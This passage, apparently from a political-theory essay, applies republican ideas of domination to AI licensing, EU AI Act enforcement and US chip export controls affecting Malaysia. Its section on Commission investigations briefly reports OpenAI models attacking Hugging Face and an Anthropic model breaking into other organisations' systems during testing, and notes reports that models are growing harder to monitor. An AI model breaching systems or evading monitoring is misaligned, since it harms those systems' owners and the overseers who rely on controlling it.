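Larkfield can challenge the decision in the EU courts. They have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine and may cancel, reduce or increase it. They can also annul a withdrawal, but they can't replace it with a milder measure. If they annul it, the Commission may decide again in light of the judgment. The judges check the law, the procedure and the accuracy of the facts, but usually leave officials some discretion on complex technical questions.

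A lawsuit does not suspend the Commission's decision, although a judge can suspend it in urgent cases. A final ruling can take many years. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for breaking competition law, and the dispute lasted until 2024, when Intel won. Judges have the fullest powers over fines, which are the easiest penalty to undo because a company can wait years to get its money back. A model taken off the market may be worthless by the time a court restores it.

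### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first known investigations concern the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and a similar incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three other organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on October 9 that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

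This breadth is relevant to Pettit's tough luck test because an official who puts similar questions to all the leading developers is less likely to be pursuing a grudge than one who writes to a single company, as Lutnick did. OpenAI and Anthropic have since received additional questions, but the incidents might have led any fair official to ask them. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

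Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as given in the Future of Life Institute's copy, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Lawyers argued in October that this means the Act doesn't cover testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

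The companies can point to the plain wording and argue that legislators could have left the exemption out if they had wanted to regulate experiments on unreleased models. The Commission can cite the preamble, which calls for risk measures throughout a model's life. It can also argue that a developer that cannot contain its models in a test has probably misjudged the risks of those it already sells. It may also matter whether the models in these tests were already on the European market, since the exemption covers models only before they are placed on it.

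If the exemption applies, the Act, like a licence that covers only release, lets developers decide for themselves how to run tests that can harm strangers. But the Commission cannot properly stretch the Act to cover those tests, because it would then be deciding the limits of its own power. The EU courts can decide which reading is right if the Commission fines either company, but the dispute may never reach a judge if the Commission accepts the exemption and drops the matter.

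### Advising, forcing a reply and overturning

Hugging Face might object if the Commission dropped the matter, and so might members of the public who fear another incident. Their options would depend on who they are, because most people who can complain to the Commission cannot make it reverse its decision.

| Who | Advise or complain? | Force a reply? | Overturn a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer under investigation | Yes | Yes, preliminary findings before a fine | Yes, through the courts |
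| Companies that build on its model | Yes | Only a chance to comment before the Commission closes a case they started | Rarely, through the courts |
| Scientific panel | Yes | Yes, a decision on each alert | No |
| Advisory Forum | Yes | No | No |
| Member governments | Yes | No express right | Yes, through the courts |
| Ordinary people | Mostly through a national authority | Sometimes, through the European Ombudsman | Almost never |

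The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate channel for companies that build products on a model. To complain, they must identify themselves and explain what the model's developer has done wrong. A company that was hacked using someone else's model does not qualify on that basis alone.

The channel is also only for complaints about developers. A European counterpart of Legion could use it to complain that Anthropic had broken the Act, but not that the Commission had wrongly taken Anthropic's model away. To challenge the Commission's decision, it would have to sue, and the EU courts generally hear such a claim only if the decision concerns the claimant directly and individually, which one customer among thousands can seldom show.

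The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 experts in June 2026. If a majority of them suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the Office two weeks to decide whether to act, although the Office can delay the start of that period by asking for more information. The Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request to obtain information from a developer, but it does not have to give reasons for closing an alert without acting.

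The Advisory Forum brings together companies, campaigners and others with an interest in AI, and can only give advice. Uuk reports that the forum elected two co-chairs at its November meeting, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views and one from Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company, to represent commercial ones.

Only the Commission can enforce these rules, but national authorities can ask it to act. Their governments sit on the AI Board, which the AI Office must inform before it takes measures in response to an alert, though the Board cannot veto them. A government that disagrees can sue, and unlike a customer, it does not have to show that the decision affects it.

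Ordinary people have the weakest position. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints from anyone about some AI products, but not complaints under Articles 53 to 55, which contain the model developers' duties. A citizen who thinks OpenAI has ignored a catastrophic risk can complain to a national authority. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* shows, the authority must take the complaint into account, and it could then ask the Commission to act. The citizen could also complain to the European Ombudsman about maladministration by the Commission. The Ombudsman can require the Commission to explain itself but cannot change its decision. Employees of AI companies have an anonymous reporting tool, which the FRONTIER Act would not give them.

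### Why Pettit wants other forums

Pettit does not want people who lose elections to rely on courts alone. Courts are expensive and mainly decide whether officials have broken the law, whereas many complaints are about decisions that are lawful but careless. An ombudsman can investigate those complaints for free.

He does not think elected politicians should hear every complaint either. In a 2004 article, *Depoliticizing Democracy*, he argued that popular anger, moral posturing and sectional interests can distort some decisions, which are better made by bodies at arm's length from politics. Criminal sentencing is a good example, since politicians can win votes by demanding harsher punishments whether or not they work. Similar pressures might affect decisions about AI, and a panel of experts has less to gain from giving in to them. After a frightening incident, a minister might want to ban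 a model that had little to do with it, and a government whose country had one successful AI company might want the Commission to spare it.

Contestation also requires more than permission to complain. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) calls for a "credible second look", which includes accessible ways to challenge a decision, impartial review and effective redress. He asks whether people accept power as rightful, not whether it dominates them, but a republican could use the same list. No single channel in the AI Act offers ordinary people all of these. They can easily complain to the Ombudsman but will get no binding remedy, and the courts that could provide one will usually not hear their cases.

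### Experts, industry and the Commission

One criticism of this approach is that it treats political questions as technical ones. The political theorist Nadia Urbinati has objected that Pettit values impartial judgement at the expense of partisan argument, in which citizens take part as equals. Experts can find out whether a model helps people to hack a power station, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk Europeans should accept in return for a better programming assistant. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites the philosopher David Estlund, who uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring from someone's superior knowledge that they are entitled to rule.

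The text of the AI Act largely avoids the fallacy, because the panel advises and the Commission decides. In practice, officials might follow the panel whenever they lack the expertise to disagree, or cite it to avoid defending an unpopular choice. It would help if the panel reported a model's capabilities separately from its recommendations. The public could then challenge the Commission's judgement about acceptable risk without disputing the tests.

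Another worry is capture, where a regulator or adviser comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. During their two-year terms, the panel's members cannot work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. But the rules let them join a developer as soon as they leave, which gives an expert who hopes to do so a reason to be lenient. A long ban on such moves would reduce this temptation, but it would also discourage some of the people who best understand frontier models from serving, since many of them have worked for the companies that build them.

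The industry has an advantage even if every expert is scrupulous, because it has most of the information. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, urged EU leaders to enforce the Act fully. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. If the EU lacks that capacity, a developer could mislead the Commission even if it had no influence over officials.

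The panel also depends heavily on the Commission. The Commission chooses the members, decides whether to renew their terms, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation, and picks who works on most tasks. Its staff run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The experts can still be frank, but a member who wants another term has some reason not to embarrass the AI Office by pressing an alert it would prefer to close. Single, longer terms would remove that reason. The Office could also be required to explain publicly why it closed each alert, leaving out confidential details.

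### How far voters control the Commission

On Lovett's procedural account, the Act is much better than the export controls that Lutnick used in June, because a developer can read its duties and the procedure in advance, and courts can correct the Commission. The Act's main weaknesses are the vague condition for a withdrawal, the lack of a time limit on interim orders, and the uncertainty over research, which a court ruling may reduce.

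The result is more mixed on the interest-tracking account. Most Europeans would avow the Act's purposes, such as protecting health and safety. A developer can sue if officials go too far, but very few people have any recourse if officials do too little. EU law allows lawsuits over a failure to act, but these rarely succeed where an institution is free to choose whether to act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission has faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. Critics can sometimes influence the Commission by embarrassing it, but this doesn't give them control over it.

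The regime does worst on the popular-control account. Europeans elect their Parliament, and their national governments, which also answer to voters, nominate the commissioners. Parliament then approves the Commission as a whole. It can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but it is hard to imagine it doing so over one AI model, and it cannot dismiss Virkkunen alone. Dzoba worries about the gap between voters and decisions, and here several more steps separate them.

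Voters' representatives also can't easily take the power back. Rost notes that delegation to unelected bodies works because those who delegate can monitor the body, assess its performance and revoke its powers. In the EU, only the Commission can normally propose legislation, so Parliament and the governments would have to wait for it to propose reducing its own powers. The Act's enforcement powers have no expiry date. If they did, the Commission would have to ask Parliament and the governments to renew them.

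Pettit would leave some decisions to appointed officials, so a defender of the Commission could argue that its distance from voters is an advantage. But Pettit wants such officials to have narrow tasks, and the Commission's are very broad. It promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade deals with the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. If it ordered the withdrawal of an American model, the company could reasonably wonder whether the decision was based on evidence or on lobbying by a rival. Europeans could wonder what the Commission had received in return if it let the model stay on the market. A separate agency with no other job would give both the company and the public less cause for suspicion.

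## Compute controls and people abroad who have no vote

American chip controls are the clearest case in AI policy of people living under a power they do not control. Since November 2026, Malaysian companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to import the most advanced AI chips, and Malaysians elect nobody who can dismiss the department's officials. Europeans, by comparison, have only loose control over the European Commission, but they do elect the Parliament that can dismiss it.

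### Tiers and caps

An exporter needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security to send chips above a certain performance level to many countries. Officials consider the buyer, the quantity and the chance that the chips will end up elsewhere. The control still applies after a chip is sold, so a company in the Malaysian state of Johor may need an American licence to sell its chips to a nearby company. It also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which includes nearly all the advanced AI chips from Taiwan.

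The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement to the whole world. The Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen US partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect a refusal.

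Every other country, including Malaysia, India and Poland, could import at most 790 million units of "total processing performance" over three years. This measure combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores nearly 16,000, so the cap came to about 50,000 H100s. The rule allowed extra room for small orders and for companies that met American security standards. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

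The bureau argued that chips could be diverted even after a sale to a trusted buyer in an allied country. It had spent a year consulting the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies. Foreign governments, like anyone else, could comment during the four months before companies had to comply.

In May 2025, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials said the rule had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review notes, and would have harmed relations with the countries in the second tier.

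The allies had influenced the decision, but they could not have required it. American colonists were in a similar position in 1766, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax they hated, and on the same day declared that it could bind them "in all cases whatsoever". The colonists could not vote that Parliament out, though some people in Britain could. The US government also kept its power, and used it eighteen months after abandoning the Diffusion Rule.

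### The November 2026 rule and the Remote Access Security Act

The new rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Sales to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports.

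The other main part of the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot import. The bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is not an export. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the new rule narrows that position without abandoning it, by regulating the supply of the chips instead of the rental. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or another embargoed country.

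That is only about 760 H100s. A change in how a data centre uses its chips can also require a licence, even if it bought them years ago. A data centre that already has Chinese customers above the threshold has until mid-February 2027 to get one.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips sold to China. Sellers may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as they ship to American customers. American officials thus eased some sales to China in the same year that they began requiring licences for Malaysia, partly because chips might go from there to China.

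Even Americans might wonder whom to hold responsible for the November rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. It took effect before the public could comment, although the bureau will accept comments until January 19, 2027.

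Congress has been considering a firmer legal basis. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House voted 369–22 in January to let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. Officials would first have to determine that the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but almost anything could count as a risk to foreign policy.

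The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it on July 30 as still moving through Congress. If it became law, elected representatives would have openly approved a power that officials now exercise indirectly. This would give only Americans better control over that power.

### The view from Johor

Suppose Congress went much further and published precise criteria for chip licences, required written reasons, let applicants appeal to a court and made the scheme expire every three years. Nurul's Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor and wants 5,000 advanced chips to provide AI services to hospitals. Her American supplier applies for a licence, and officials refuse because they think the chips might reach China.

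The supplier can appeal, but it has plenty of other customers and may not bother. Nurul was not the applicant, so nobody has to show her the evidence or listen to her unless Congress has given foreign buyers those rights. The renewal vote lets Americans reconsider the scheme, but they may want a stricter one.

Under an exemption like the present one, an American-owned data centre next door can get the same chips without a licence. This may be justified, since American officials can supervise American companies more easily. But Nurul cannot tell whether the officials had evidence against her or wanted to help her competitor. On Pettit's tough luck test, she has no good reason to put the refusal down to bad luck.

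Her government has nowhere effective to take the case. The International Court of Justice could hear it only if the United States agreed. World Trade Organization panels hear trade disputes, but the United States has blocked appointments to the organization's appeal body, so the losing country can leave a case undecided indefinitely by appealing. Foreign companies sometimes sue in American courts. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker, did so after the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist, but in 2022 the D.C. Circuit read the department's powers broadly and refused to suspend the listing.

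Malaysia's real situation is not much better than the imaginary one. The country has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two days after Washington announced the November rule, Malaysia's trade minister was still seeking clarification. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he would notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially told him what it required.

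The minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, later asked the United States for a list of buyers. In AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026), he asks how his officials can enforce the rule "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". The Commerce Department has said that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia could therefore face restrictions for failing to enforce a rule that it did not make, against companies that it cannot identify.

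Malaysia still has some bargaining power. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, would accept American conditions on where American companies may send the chips they produce in Malaysia. He said the country had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its semiconductor industry. But he refused similar limits on Chinese companies.

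The US government prevents Nvidia from selling chips to Nurul, although both want the sale. It can also stop her from selling chips she already owns to another Malaysian, which goes well beyond keeping its own technology to itself. The objection that a country does not dominate foreigners by declining to share its technology would be a good one if the government were the seller, but the seller is Nvidia.

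### Members, the affected and the subjected

Republican theorists disagree about whether any of this gives Nurul a claim against the United States. Some think a state owes freedom from domination only to its own members, who obey its laws and support its institutions throughout their lives. On this view, she should look to the Malaysian government for protection.

But the Malaysian government cannot provide it. *Resisting the Global Leviathan* (Linger, 2017) quotes Pettit's argument that if an outside agency dominated a state, "its citizens would also be dominated by that agency". The members-only view may establish who has a duty to help Nurul, but it cannot show that she is free.

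A much more generous view, the all-affected principle, gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Refusing Nurul the chips affects her patients' hospitals, investors who might move their money to Vietnam, people whom a misused model might harm, and the Chinese companies that the controls are meant to stop. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken seriously, the principle would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. A milder version would only require American officials to consider all these people's interests, but it would leave the officials with as much power as before.

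The all-subjected principle is narrower, giving a say only to the people whom a state commands and threatens to punish. Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist, used it in 2008 to argue that a state owes foreigners a say in its border controls, since it uses force against them too. The hospitals would not qualify, but Nurul would, because American officials can penalise her if she passes chips to a forbidden customer. A hearing and an appeal would give her a more proportionate say than a vote for Congress, since she has to obey only one set of American rules.

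This is the more practical principle, but a government can get round it by giving the order to somebody else. If it forbade Nvidia to sell to Nurul, it would command only Nvidia, but she still could not buy from the company. Pettit's definition of interference covers this case because the order removes one of her options, even though Nvidia receives it. A republican should therefore give contestation rights to the buyers whose purchases officials can block, as well as to the companies officials can punish.

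### Blocs, treaties and citizens

Other republicans want to protect people abroad by protecting their states. In a 2010 article on the law of peoples, Pettit proposed international rules that would restrain powerful states, and blocs in which weaker states could together balance them. Four of the five countries in the November rule belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, so they could bargain as a group. But they compete for the same data centres, and a country that agreed to American terms first might take investment from the others.

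China has used its bargaining power to win a concession from the United States. Beijing often denounces American chip controls, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that it did so in July. It got further in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need. In return for relief from those restrictions, the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its blacklist to thousands of affiliated companies. Malaysia has nothing comparable to withhold. In any case, Linger points out that in 1997 Pettit rejected this kind of mutual deterrence between individuals because it would lead to a war of all against all.

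By 2014 Pettit preferred multilateral agreements under which each state could exercise its sovereign liberties. Linger objects that the states themselves would have to uphold these agreements, and cites Pettit's own argument that if I vow not to interfere with you, I still have power over you, because "the option continues to lie within my capacity". For example, Malaysia has a right to complain at the World Trade Organization, but the country it would be complaining about has disabled the appeals process.

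Linger proposes an overarching authority that is strong enough to discipline states and that individuals can direct. This would give Malaysia a real check on the United States, but the authority would need enormous power, and Malaysians would then have to worry about who controlled it.

In 2016, Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni defended a less drastic view, in which free states dominate neither their own people nor one another, and international institutions regulate what individual states no longer can. On their view, denying Malaysia chips is worst when it leaves the country unable to govern its own economy. Refusing one shipment would hardly do that, but the standing power to cut off an industry worth US$100 billion might.

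Any approach that works only through states can miss people whom a foreign power reaches directly. Linger's example is a country that closes its borders to everyone with blue eyes. Such a country controls blue-eyed individuals all over the world without coercing any particular government. The June ban on foreigners' use of two Anthropic models worked this way.

James Bohman, another republican theorist, would let citizens in many overlapping communities start a deliberation about the rules they live under. Nurul could then put the treatment of foreign-owned data centres on the agenda even if Anwar had traded away her interests to get better terms for a larger company. This is an advantage, but she also needs someone who can grant the licence when the deliberation ends. Linger also doubts that Bohman's scheme would leave states able to secure justice at home.

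### Risks that people abroad did not accept

A defender of chip controls can reply that the people AI could harm have no vote either. A nurse in Kuala Lumpur never agreed to the risk that someone will use an AI model to start an epidemic, whether a company trained it in California, Shenzhen or Johor. If the United States dropped its controls until foreigners had a say in them, more developers might gain the power to endanger her, and she would have no control over those developers either.

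This is a strong argument against abolishing the controls, but it applies only to controls that reduce the danger. The Diffusion Rule was also meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security treated technological leadership as a national security requirement in its own right. A policy that restrains everyone except the leader does not protect the nurse from the leader's models.

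The danger also does not determine who should oversee the controls. If officials learn that a shipment is about to reach a weapons laboratory, they should stop it first and hold a hearing afterwards. But the United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022, and four years is long enough to set up a complaints procedure for foreign buyers.

### A jointly run compute agreement

If governments jointly licensed large purchases of AI chips, Malaysia would need an equal part in making the rules for the system to be less dominating than American control. Votes in proportion to chip production would leave the United States and Taiwan in charge. One vote per state would be fairer to governments than to people, since a Malaysian would have about eight times the weight of an Indonesian. The members could instead require a majority of states that also represented a majority of their combined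 population. The European Union uses a similar rule, with higher thresholds, for most of its laws.

Giving their government a seat would work well for Malaysians, who can vote that government out. It would do much less for a Chinese engineer, who cannot. But excluding undemocratic states would leave out China, and the agreement could not control the risk without it.

The members would also need a dispute panel whose rulings took effect even if the most powerful member objected. Its judges could stay in office until their successors arrived, so that the panel wouldn't run out of judges as the World Trade Organization's appeal body did. Nurul should be able to bring a case herself, since her government might have diplomatic reasons not to. Some of the evidence would come from intelligence agencies, so the panel would need something like the European rules that let a company's outside experts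 read confidential evidence that the company itself may not see.

A right to leave is harder to design. Members could be bound to an institution that had stopped serving them if they had no such right, but a country free to leave could obtain its chips, withdraw and train whatever it liked. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

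But republican freedom does not require the ability to leave immediately. Andrea had to give a day's notice to get back the key to her alcohol cupboard, and she still controlled the arrangement. The agreement could require two years' notice, with inspections continuing throughout. After a country left, inspections could still cover any chips it had bought as a member. Nuclear suppliers often impose a similar condition on the materials they sell.

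The harm from a country's exit would depend on which country left. If Malaysia left, the other members could stop supplying the advanced chips it imports, and its existing stock would be outdated within a few years. The United States would take with it the companies that design most of the world's AI chips, and could use the threat of leaving to get its way on everything else. The other members would have some leverage, because Taiwan makes most of those chips and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments could agree in advance not to supply a country that withdrew.

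Malaysia would face the same penalty and could less easily bear it. The members could fairly refuse to sell advanced chips to a country that no longer accepted inspections, since those sales were the reason for the inspections. If they also threatened Malaysia's other trade, as the Commerce Department now threatens countries that tolerate evasion, Malaysia would have little choice about staying.

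## Whether checking compliance makes the objection empirical

Evidence about who controls the licensing officials might answer the objection that AI licensing is a form of domination. Whether a court could have stopped Lutnick in June 2026 is a question of fact, and so is whether Malaysia could stop the United States from cutting off its chips. People who make the objection often present it as one of principle, which no evidence could answer. They are partly right, because evidence that licensing works well would not answer it.

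### The objection step by step

In its simplest form, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Uncontrolled power over a person's important choices wrongs that person, whatever the holder does with it.
2. This licensing regime gives officials uncontrolled power over such choices.
3. Therefore, this regime wrongs the people under it.

The first premise is a moral claim, so no study of licensing offices could confirm or refute it. Kolodny would reject it, since he thinks the real evil is being another person's inferior. Pettit accepts it where the basic liberties are at stake, but he separates having a complaint from having someone to blame. Workers whom the law leaves at an employer's mercy have a complaint against the state, which could change the law, even if the employer did nothing to acquire the power. Similarly, an engineer could complain about a legislature's careless licensing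 statute without accusing any official of misconduct.

The second premise is about a particular regime, and it could be false. The objection to licensing therefore depends on facts about the controls, but not on the outcomes of licensing. Similarly, suppose a man contests his aunt's will, claiming that somebody forged her signature. Whether the will divides her property fairly is irrelevant to his case, but his cousins can defeat it by proving that she signed.

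A supporter therefore can't answer the objection by pointing to attacks that licensing has prevented, because the objection doesn't depend on outcomes. Whether it holds still depends on facts about the licensing system, so an opponent is mistaken to refuse to look at how the appeals work because the objection is one of principle.

### The facts that matter

Facts about the law are usually the easiest to establish, because anyone who can read the statute can find out who may refuse a licence, on what grounds, and whether a judge can reverse the decision in time.

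Finding out what officials do takes more work. They may send every applicant the same paragraph and call it a statement of reasons, or hold hearings after they have made up their minds. A safeguard may also fall out of use, as when Congress neglected the meetings it was supposed to hold to consider ending national emergencies.

The hardest facts to check are about what would happen if officials defied the law. Republicans need to know this because a control must hold even when officials want to escape it. A well-run country may have no examples to study, but we can know that a fuse will blow in a power surge without waiting for one, because we know how fuses work. We can likewise ask whether an office's staff would carry out an order a court had cancelled, whether cloud companies would obey the court or the director, and whether an official who ignored a judge would lose her job. Past attempts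 at defiance in other agencies would be useful evidence.

In Pettit's theory, whether officials dominate anyone also depends on what they believe about their own power. He argues that someone who does not know she has the means to interfere cannot yet interfere at will, and so does not yet dominate anyone. Suppose nobody in the Commerce Department had realised before June 2026 that it could use an export-control letter against an AI model. On this view, Anthropic's engineers and customers came under the department's power when somebody noticed the possibility, although the law had not changed. This seems to understate the problem with the earlier law, which already gave the department this power, whether or not anyone had noticed it. In any case, the department has known about the power since June.

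### Two regimes with the same record

Suppose two countries, Norland and Courtland, each receive 100 applications for AI licences in a year and refuse three. In both countries, the three refused models gave untrained people substantial help in making nerve agents, and the other 97 did not. Norland's licensing director may refuse any application without explaining herself, and no court can overrule her. Courtland's director must send each refused applicant written reasons within 30 days, and a court that finds them inadequate can order her to grant the licence.

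Comparing outcomes would show no difference between Norland and Courtland. If outside experts decided all 200 applications again without seeing the applicants' names, they would agree with both directors on every one. For a republican, however, all 100 applicants in Norland were under the director's arbitrary power, including the 97 who got their licences. In Courtland, not even the three applicants who were refused were under such power, provided the court does its job and the rest of the system is in order.

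The two statutes could mislead us about this difference, because Courtland's judges might owe their jobs to the director, or Norland might have a strict minister who quietly reverses the director's mistakes. We would learn more from the bad refusals that each director considered and abandoned. Suppose a developer in each country has publicly called the director incompetent, and each director drafts a refusal in revenge. Courtland's director drops it when her lawyer warns her that the court would overturn it. Norland's director drops it after calming down overnight. Both developers get their licences, so the annual figures stay the same. But the directors' emails would show that only Courtland's developer had any protection besides the director's conscience.

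Many offices would have no such emails, because nobody there happened to feel vindictive that year. A researcher could then compare decisions before and after a director left. If decisions in Norland depend on the director's character, her successor might treat similar models quite differently, while decisions in Courtland should change less.

The researcher could also study the applicants. Norland's developers have more reason to hire the director's friends, praise her at conferences and keep quiet about her errors. But this evidence needs care, because timid people may defer to an official who has no power over them, and defiant people may refuse to defer to one who does. Pettit's theory is about whether people have good reason to fear or defer, which a survey of their feelings would not establish.

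### Whether domination is only a probability

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a version of freedom as non-interference, would question whether Norland's applicants are any less free than Courtland's. *The Republican Dilemma* (Moen 2020) describes their "pure negative" conception, on which people are unfree only when others physically prevent them from doing something. A developer who faces a fine can still release a model, but she is prevented from releasing it and keeping all her money. On this view, her freedom depends on how many such combinations of actions she can perform and how likely other people are to prevent them.

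This explains much of what republicans dislike about domination. An engineer whose work depends on the director's mood may be able to publish her research or criticise the director, but probably not both. Carter and Kramer think a power takes away no freedom if it makes nobody's interference more likely. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but prefers to live alone. According to Simpson, Kramer accepts that the giant dominates his neighbours but denies that he makes them less free.

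Simple arithmetic shows where the two sides disagree. Let *h* be the chance that a director wants to refuse a deserving applicant, and *p* the chance that the refusal would stand if she made it. The chance of a wrongful refusal is *h* × *p*.

| | Norland | Courtland |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the director wants a wrongful refusal (*h*) | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that it would stand (*p*) | 100% | 10% |
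| Chance of a wrongful refusal (*h* × *p*) | 1% | 1% |
| The same chance under a director with *h* = 50% | 50% | 5% |

Norland has the more fair-minded director, and Courtland has the court. Carter and Kramer hold that an applicant facing a 1% risk is equally free in either country, other things being equal. Republicans care most about *p*. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) want protections that make non-interference as probable as possible whatever the powerful party wants, however unlikely that party is to want something bad.

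But *p* is also a probability, so the second premise is open to evidence on the republican view too. If Carter and Kramer are right, the bigger change is to the first premise. Whether an uncontrolled power took away freedom would then depend on what its holder was likely to do with it. The objector would have to forecast how often officials would prevent people from acting, and could no longer object on principle.

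Pettit replies, in a phrase Simpson quotes, that people cannot make themselves free "by cozying up to the powerful". If freedom depended only on the odds of interference, Norland's developers could become freer by charming the director. Carter and Kramer can answer that having to be charming also restricts a developer, who cannot then be rude as well. That is a fair answer for most developers, but some would have been charming anyway, and a kind director might not need to be charmed.

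The historian Quentin Skinner, who did much to recover this idea of liberty from Roman and early modern writers, holds that even a slave whose master lives abroad and never visits is unfree. In his view, if we can predict that the master will stay away, the slave is lucky but no freer.

Evidence cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept the same figures for *h* and *p*. But the disagreement may matter less for licensing offices than for giants. A giant may keep his temperament for life, but an office changes its director every few years, and nobody knows much about a future director's *h*. So anyone who wants a low risk of wrongful refusals over twenty years has good reason to ask for a court, whichever theory they hold.

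Moen similarly argues, in general terms, that the protection Pettit asks for also promotes pure negative freedom. Moen thinks republicans could make their ideal distinct only by counting fewer restrictions as losses of freedom and demanding firmer protection against the rest. This would mean shaping citizens' preferences more than a society with many ways of life could accept.

Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, also argue that if the mere possibility of a constraint makes people unfree, then unfreedom is everywhere. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby, and found it absurd to suppose that everyone became freer when the general gave them up. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, accepts this consequence, arguing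 that the general did have arbitrary power over the people within range and that the case shows which safeguards were missing, such as a system for tracking old weapons.

Pettit limits the problem by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It was possible *for* the general to fire his missiles, because he had them, but it is only possible *that* some other general will acquire missiles one day. Only an existing power dominates anyone, though a possible future power is a concern in proportion to its likelihood. On this view, Norland's director dominates developers now, but the director of an office that no parliament has yet created does not.

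### Whether any state could pass

If Simpson is right, checking the controls on a licensing office is pointless, because no state could satisfy the republican condition. However good the law is, enough people acting together could defy it and do as they liked to any individual.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom can interfere with him together, though none can do so alone. If one master is ready to interfere and the other two are kind, the slave is plainly at the mercy of the kind ones, since either could change her mind. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated if all three are kind, because even though interference would take two changes of mind instead of one, he would still depend on their goodwill and have reason to flatter them.

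Pettit cannot easily dismiss the masters' power as merely hypothetical, because his own theory relies on citizens being able to resist a lawless government before they have organised to do so. Simpson argues that if the citizens' power is real, the masters' power is too.

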